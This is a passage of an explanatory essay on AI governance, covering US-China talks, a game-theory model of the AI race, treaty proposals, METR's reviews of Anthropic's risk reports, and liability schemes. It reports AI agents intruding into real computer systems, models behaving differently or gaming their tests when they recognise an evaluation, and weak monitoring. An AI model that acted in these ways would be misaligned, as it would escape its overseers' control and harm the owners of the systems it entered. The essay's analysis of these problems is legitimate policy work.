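| Incident channel, September | Both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Guardrails, November | Trump | What they are |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent, in an interview | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

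After Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covered much less than Bessent's version but was clearer. Bessent's version is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct in February, when it punished Anthropic after the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare.

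The White House announced that the two countries would call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In November, Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence". In American documents, "super intelligence" covers both ordinary chatbots and systems that outperform every human expert, so a promise about it could concern either.

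AI was also only one of many subjects, including tariffs, Taiwan and Iran. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, had concluded in May that Xi seemed to be emphasizing such stability to prolong a truce in the trade war and gain time. If so, the AI talks could end when the truce does.

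The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

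### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese (Zhipu AI), promised to publish safety frameworks.

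The agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The names of the summits also shifted away from safety, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

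The most durable result of the Bletchley Park summit is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but independent scientists write the report, and they recommend no particular policies. It gives officials in countries without AI specialists the same facts that officials in Washington and Beijing have. Shared facts matter because negotiators can hardly agree on limits if they disagree about what AI systems can do.

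Its annual schedule is a weakness. The 2026 edition appeared before the intrusions by OpenAI's agents. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows 3.3 to 8 times between editions. Bengio's team has published shorter updates in between, which helps, but a government that relied only on the main edition would be planning for systems much weaker than the current ones.

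### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The panel's job is similar to that of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its members come from many more countries than build advanced AI, which matters because an extinction risk affects everyone, including Brazilians and Nigerians, who had no say in what Trump and Xi discussed.

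The United States opposes this arrangement. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials argue that the UN is exceeding its role and that international bodies should not control AI. They have some reason to worry about delay, since negotiations among 193 countries can take years. But the panel has no power to control AI, since it cannot inspect a company or demand documents. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could not check the promise that Bessent described.

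China has been more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Hosting the organization would also increase China's influence. The Chinese government has not offered outside inspectors access to its laboratories, which would be a harder commitment than supporting global governance.

### The race as a game

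Both governments could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still race. A simple game makes this clear. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. Leading alone is worth 10, being level with the other is worth 5, and trailing is worth 0. If either country races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both of them 100. On average, that takes 100*p* from each result:

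| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −100*p*, B gets 10 − 100*p* |
| A races | A gets 10 − 100*p*, B gets −100*p* | A gets 5 − 100*p*, B gets 5 − 100*p* |

Suppose that B holds back. A gains by racing only if

10 − 100*p* > 5

which means that *p* is below 5%. Now suppose that B races. A gets 5 − 100*p* by racing too, and −100*p* by holding back. Racing is better by 5 however large *p* is, because B has already created the danger and A cannot remove it by staying out.

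If *p* is 3%, each country therefore races no matter what the other does. Each gets 2, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better communication would not help, since each side would still gain by breaking its word.

If *p* is 10%, racing alone pays 0, and holding back together pays 5. Neither country wants to race if the other holds back. But if A expects B to race, A would get −5 by racing and −10 by holding back, so it races as well. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects of the other. If *q* is the probability that B holds back, as A sees it, A does better by holding back when

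*q* > 0.05 / *p*

At a *p* of 10%, A has to think B is more likely than not to be holding back. At 50%, a one-in-ten chance is enough. If both governments accepted MIRI's figure of over 90%, each would need only about a 6% chance that the other was holding back. Much of the difficulty of agreeing on a treaty therefore comes from disagreement about the danger. Estimates by forecasters and AI researchers fall on both sides of 5%.

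Verification can help even below that line. Suppose that B has a probability *d* of discovering A's cheating early enough to catch up. A then ends up level instead of ahead, so on average cheating pays 10 − 5*d* − 100*p*. This is less than the 5 from mutual restraint when

*d* > 1 − 20*p*

The less dangerous the countries believe AI to be, the more likely their inspectors have to be to detect cheating. If *p* is 3%, a 40% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but if *p* is 1%, the chance has to be 80%.

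### What the game leaves out

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If the catastrophe were valued at −1,000 instead of −100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a *p* of 0.5%. If leading were worth only 6, because new technology spreads slowly through an economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would stop being worthwhile at 1%. Fear of the rival makes racing more attractive. A government that expected to be dominated might value trailing at −20. At a *p* of 10%, it would then have to be 83% sure, rather than 50%, that the other side was holding back before it did the same.

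The game also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two, but a country with no competitor could take more time over safety. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. This is the best argument for restraint by one country alone, though nobody has measured how much a second racer adds to the risk.

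Governments decide repeatedly whether to cooperate. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and at each one they can respond to what the other has done since the last. This repetition makes cooperation easier, because a government that cheats will be trusted less later. It no longer helps if one side believes it can win outright before the other responds, and some people expect superintelligence to make such a win possible.

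A country also does not act as a single unit. American companies would race each other even if China had no AI industry, and a leader who wins a race gets the credit while the whole world shares the risk. The two countries' positions are also unequal. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. A freeze would make the American lead permanent, so China would want something in return. Poorer countries got a fund when they joined the ozone treaty, but money is unlikely to persuade China to accept staying behind.

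### Three proposals

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that halts work towards superintelligence everywhere. In their book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 unless inspectors monitor them. Eight such chips, each doing 0.4 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would take about 990 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. The limit is so low because training methods improve. If a better method needed only a thousandth of the computing, the same eight chips could finish in a year, so the treaty would also ban research into more efficient methods.

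The treaty would be enforced by force if necessary, including by bombing a data centre whose owner refused to stop. This makes sense if the alternative is almost certain death, but much less to someone who puts the risk at 1%, since an attack on a nuclear power could start a war that kills billions. The treaty would also require governments to police science, including mathematics on a whiteboard, in a way that democracies have rarely accepted in peacetime.

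Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar demand the day before the Washington summit. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Everyone can understand a ban, which is an advantage over vaguer rules. But inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished it, and companies do not know in advance exactly what a training run will produce.

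Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, has a more modest plan. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries need to agree only about catastrophe, and can leave aside censorship, surveillance and military use. Neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. Instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit, they would agree in advance on warning signs:

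- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research without people.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests.
- Biological or hacking abilities rise sharply.
- A developer suddenly uses far more computing power.
- Developers adopt methods that leave people less able to see what their systems are doing.

If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating likely enough to be found, and the consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice. In the game above, that means raising *d* and adding a penalty.

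Her confidence comes partly from experience. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and includes both the United States and China. Its members review each other's laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Criminals still launder huge sums every year. Making most banks behave better is a success against money laundering, but a similar system might not be enough for a technology where a single failure could be catastrophic.

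Some of the warning signs have arguably appeared already, which makes it hard to set limits. METR estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and several models have behaved differently when they recognised a test. Negotiators who set the limits above today's level risk setting them too high, but lower limits would force development to slow as soon as the pact took effect, and Trump and Xi have shown no sign of wanting that. China would also have to let outsiders take the same measurements in its laboratories, or Washington would be slowing down on the basis of American data alone.

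*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that any ambitious plan is unlikely to succeed in normal times, and that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. Past crises give this some support. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole came two years before the Montreal Protocol. The 2026 talks also fit the pattern, since the incident channel followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers.

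Relying on a crisis to bring about an agreement is risky, however. The crisis might be too small to change minds, or so large that people do not survive it. Each government might also blame the other and race harder. The most useful response to Chatham House's argument is to draft terms and test inspection methods in advance, so that leaders have a substantive agreement to sign when they are frightened enough to act.

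### The WeChat worm

Two weeks before the Washington summit, the news site Semafor published *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (2026), a column by its technology reporter J.D. Capelouto. A security flaw in the Chinese messaging app WeChat evidently prompted the column. Capelouto (2026) had reported the flaw the day before in *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool*.

Researchers at Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, California, used AI to look for weaknesses in WeChat's voice calls. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reports that they found one in two days. In another week they had built a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. Victims did not have to click on anything or answer the call.

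*美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then took over another Android phone's account in the same way. An attacker had to be among the victim's contacts, but each captured account gave access to a new set of contacts. WeChat had about 1.44 billion monthly accounts. A US security company used AI to find the flaw. In the past, such work might have taken a larger team of experts several months.

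Calif reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, in July. Tencent fixed it on its own servers, so users did not need to do anything, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. An American company had protected more than a billion people, most of them in China, while the two governments had no incident channel. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told Capelouto that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders".

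States may have worse incentives than companies here. An American intelligence agency that found the flaw could have kept it secret and used it to read Chinese officials' messages. China's government has a similar temptation, because a 2021 regulation requires companies to report weaknesses in their products to it within two days, possibly before they have fixed them.

But cooperation was easier here than it would be in a race to superintelligence. Calif gained publicity, Tencent gained a safer product, and neither lost anything to a competitor. In the terms of the game, each did better by cooperating, whatever the other did. Calif also had no way to force Tencent to act. The outcome depended on who found the flaw first, since a criminal with the same AI model could have built the same worm and released it. The episode is good evidence that governments should not try to run all of AI safety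 themselves, but weak evidence that companies could restrain each other when restraint means losing to a competitor.

### Why an agreement still needs states

Only governments can sign a treaty, send inspectors into a foreign data centre or impose sanctions on a country that cheats. They also control access to chips, the main bottleneck. When the Commerce Department restricted chip exports in November, companies had to obey, and no campaign group or scientific panel could have given that order. If China refused to let inspectors in, access to chips might change its mind, whereas an appeal from American scientists probably would not.

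In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that everyone in power expects somebody else to solve the problem. Policymakers in Washington told them that the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix it. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally. As of August 2025, they had seen no serious government response. Yet even these critics propose a treaty, which would give governments more power over AI than almost any other plan would.

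A government that signs an agreement may also fail to ratify it, or may later withdraw. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and few controversial treaties have won that many in recent decades. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Even a ratified treaty may not last. In 1972 the Senate approved a treaty limiting missile defences, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

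## What companies, employees and outside evaluators can do without the state

Companies need no treaty or law to test a model, delay its release or let outsiders examine it, and in 2026 they did all three to some degree. The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria show that restraint is possible without a law, but they had no investors to repay and few competitors.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

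In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own models. The part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests mainly on five claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic has missed.
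4. They might have severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but the expected harm from it is low.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it, though Anthropic is less sure of this if the misalignment affects everything the model does.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. It had previously called the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is.

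METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, so they had to rely on the company's account of its own tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

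METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A simple formula shows why the reason matters:

risk = chance that a model has catastrophic goals × chance that it could achieve them × chance that nobody stops it

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If the model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to, the risk is 2.5%, which is 50 times higher even though its goals and the safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so reassurance based on limited abilities may not last long.

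METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which it lists as a limitation of its assessment. Training may also simply teach models to do well on alignment tests, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

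Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, even the public version disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

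### Evaluators who need an invitation

The prospect of outside scrutiny can make a company examine its own records more carefully. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts to share with METR in August came across some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

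METR later gained much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. The company also gave up its veto over publication. It could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered.

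This arrangement produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic told METR that it had cut evidence from the accompanying assessment of its research speed to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is sensible if competition between developers adds to the danger, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

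Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has few staff, and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that apply to financial auditors. METR's reviews are critical enough to show that these ties have not made it a mouthpiece, but they can't show what a less friendly evaluator would have found. Transluce needed no invitation to trace some of OpenAI's agents through public records, but it could see far less than METR.

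Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to talk about verification because companies' claims about loss of control are too general to prove right or wrong. She wants evaluators to investigate the main questions as scientists would and to publish as much evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, academics could join the debate, and readers could judge how good the evaluators were. But she expects that keeping the risk acceptably low will also require common standards enforced on every company, including those abroad. METR can publish evidence for such standards but has no power to enforce them. Its president, Chris Painter, took some of that evidence to a Senate subcommittee in September, according to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

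### Promises that companies can rewrite

The threshold that Anthropic's models may have crossed comes from the company's safety framework. In such a framework, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to respond if those abilities reach a certain level. Depending on the danger, the response may be tighter security, a restricted release or a halt to training. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

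OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how a framework is supposed to work. The company tested a forthcoming model, Astra, and found that it had made significant progress in coding and hacking. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the model's development because Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). No law required the pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

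Companies have also weakened their promises. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version of its framework, from early 2026, dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had made important decisions based on the old promises. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

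A law can add to the problem. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than its voluntary one and does not restrict how Anthropic uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility has some merit, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative three years later, and a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, so a company that can drop the promise then has given the public little assurance.

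Even a company that means to keep its promises may break one without noticing. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen out dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons.

### What employees asked for

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher total. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown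 in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

Employees can influence companies because companies still depend on their skills. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Employees may also use their influence against oversight. When the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success.

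In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of three US states also urged the companies to "work together" to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. They were asking the companies to organise the slowdown that the employees had asked the government to organise.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has put forward the most detailed plans of any company leader. During 2026, he went from supporting laws that made companies disclose more to asking for a government that could stop them.

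| Proposal | What it would do | What it needs from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research | A law, with fines that rise for repeat offenders |
| Employees' letter, July | Develop ways to slow automated AI research | Leadership of an international effort |
| Amodei's essay, September | Put outside evaluators inside every frontier developer and slow development | Permission for competitors to discuss safety |
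| Amodei's essay, November | Require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and delay the use of much stronger models in AI research | A law, and the power to block risky training |

In June Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration is a good example in one respect, because it can ground an aircraft without the manufacturer's agreement. But it has relied heavily on Boeing's employees to certify Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found serious weaknesses in that system. An AI regulator with too few experts might depend on developers in the same way, and it could not learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

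In September, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down, but only Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. If progress is twice as fast as it was, as METR estimated, a company that stopped all progress for 90 days would give up what used to take about six months. Amodei's proposal would set a company back less because other research could continue, but it would still be a serious sacrifice if competitors did not wait too.

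The details of such laws matter as much as the principle. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that state laws should remain in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. The company later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The draft leaked, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposals, which described how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace them.

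Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", repeating his earlier charge against Anthropic. The charge does not explain everything in the plan, because a government that could block Anthropic's next training run would have more power over Anthropic than over a start-up that could not afford such a run.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

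Competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Customers can switch to a better model, researchers can move to a company with more computing power, and investors expect a return. Calvin notes that Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing, which it must pay for largely by selling AI. After the White House accord in September, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", an argument that makes safety a reason to keep up.

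Companies still have some room to act alone. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after that summer's incidents. She thinks companies could do more of this, but not enough to make the risk acceptable for long.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to that of countries in an arms race. Unlike countries, companies have a government above them that can enforce a contract. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

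On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone would be weak evidence of an agreement, since each company is free to decide for itself to slow down. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law, which is one advantage of appealing to Washington. But the lawsuit could discourage the private, detailed conversations that a workable slowdown would need.

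Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods, but agreements to limit training would need firmer protection, and officials would have to check that the companies were not also fixing prices or shutting out newcomers.

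The same problem affects the common standards that signatories of the Joint Commitment plan to write. The American nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect each plant and report the results to its managers. An accident at one company could close everyone's reactors, so the operators had good reason to press careless ones to improve. The institute also works alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. AI companies have no such regulator, and they compete much more directly than power companies, most of which had local monopolies when the institute began.

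### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to combine private expertise with public authority. A government would set a target, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, could pay enough to attract experts, and would lose their licences if the companies they oversee missed the target.

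This could reduce a government's shortage of experts, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose that each of five regulators has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model, independently of the others. If a company can keep asking until one says yes, the chance that it gets approval is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The government could allow each company only one attempt or choose the regulator itself, but it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid competing agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Investors and officials learned of the mistake from the losses, but for an extinction risk the government would have to catch such a mistake before anything went wrong.

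### Liability and insurance

Liability works without a regulator who understands the technology. If companies must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and their insurers have a reason to check on them. After steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century, American insurers began inspecting boilers as a condition of covering them. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a company that ran AI agents without monitoring them.

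Liability should help most with frequent, moderate harms such as the intrusions of 2026. It is a weak deterrent against extinction because no company could pay the damages and nobody would be left to sue. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 8.3 billion lives are worth $83 quadrillion. A company worth $2 trillion could lose at most $2 trillion, about one part in 41,500 of that. Its owners would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but competition can lead people to accept risks they would never choose if everyone could stop together.

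The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes an accident that a company can pay for, the court would add damages for the much worse accident that might have happened. If there was a one-in-a-million chance that the same failure would have killed everyone, the addition would be

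0.000001 × $83 quadrillion = $83 billion

The threat of such damages would make companies take small warnings seriously. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million risk, and an error by a factor of ten would change the damages to $8.3 billion or $830 billion. The method also works only if a minor accident happens first. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, so legislators would probably have to change the law.

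Insurers have asked for government help with smaller dangers than an AI catastrophe. In the 1950s they would not fully cover a major nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the operators' liability and promised public money for losses beyond their private insurance. That made nuclear power possible, but it weakened the operators' financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. AI companies that obtained a similar limit would have even less reason to fear a catastrophe.

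### Bengio's network of non-profit laboratories

Yoshua Bengio does not trust companies or any single government to build the most powerful AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he accepted that regulation could reduce the risk considerably, but expected that some countries would regulate weakly and that some companies, armies or criminals would ignore the rules. He therefore argued that humanity also needed safe AI systems able to protect people against a rogue one.

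Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would develop these systems. They would share discoveries with each other but keep the most sensitive ones secret from outsiders. Governments would provide most of the money, and an organisation linked to the United Nations would coordinate the work. The rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance.

Bengio argues against relying on companies because the safest design may not be the most profitable. For example, an AI that cannot act by itself is safer but has fewer uses. He also argues against relying on a single government, because it might use the technology against rivals or its own opponents, and even a democracy can become a dictatorship. If one member of the network misused its AI or accidentally created a rogue one, the others would have systems of similar strength.

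More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of creating a rogue AI. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

A single laboratory with nobody to contain its failure would carry a 2% risk. The network of laboratories would be safer only if the other laboratories could contain a rogue AI at least 79% of the time. Bengio admitted that nobody yet knew how to build AI that was guaranteed to be safe, so the defenders might also go wrong. Secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to catch mistakes, and China might see a secret AI project run by democracies as another competitor in the race.

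Money is another obstacle. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with about $30 million from donors, or 0.006% of Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals. A few laboratories could do useful safety research on modest budgets, but they could not match the leading companies' systems without government money on the scale of those companies' spending. The plan removes governments from day-to-day control but needs them for funds, rules and permission to use the defences. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still argued that AI's dangers called for global management.

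### Who holds the outsiders to account?

If private groups took over the main decisions about AI, people who disagreed would have few ways to object. Voters can remove an elected government, courts can overrule it, and journalists can demand many of its documents, but the public has no such power over Anthropic, METR, an insurer or a campaign group. Company directors answer to shareholders, and evaluators answer to their own boards and donors. Employees who force a company to change course may be right, but nobody chose them to decide for everyone else.

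Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that companies as large as Anthropic should face harsh criticism almost every day, and called resistance to corporate power healthy. He also defended his strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards, which he calls a "race to the top". But the strategy depends on the public accepting Anthropic's view of when leading does more good than harm.

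Elections have limits too. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American government can be fully accountable to its voters while putting everyone else at risk. Governments also keep military AI secret, and voters cannot judge programmes they don't know about. Evaluators and employees who publish evidence make elected leaders more accountable, provided those leaders keep the power to decide.

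When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies, he compared them to the officials who supervise banks from within. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and legislators can question the agency that employs them, but neither is true of METR at Anthropic. Even legal authority does not guarantee effective supervision. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed concluded in its own review that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.
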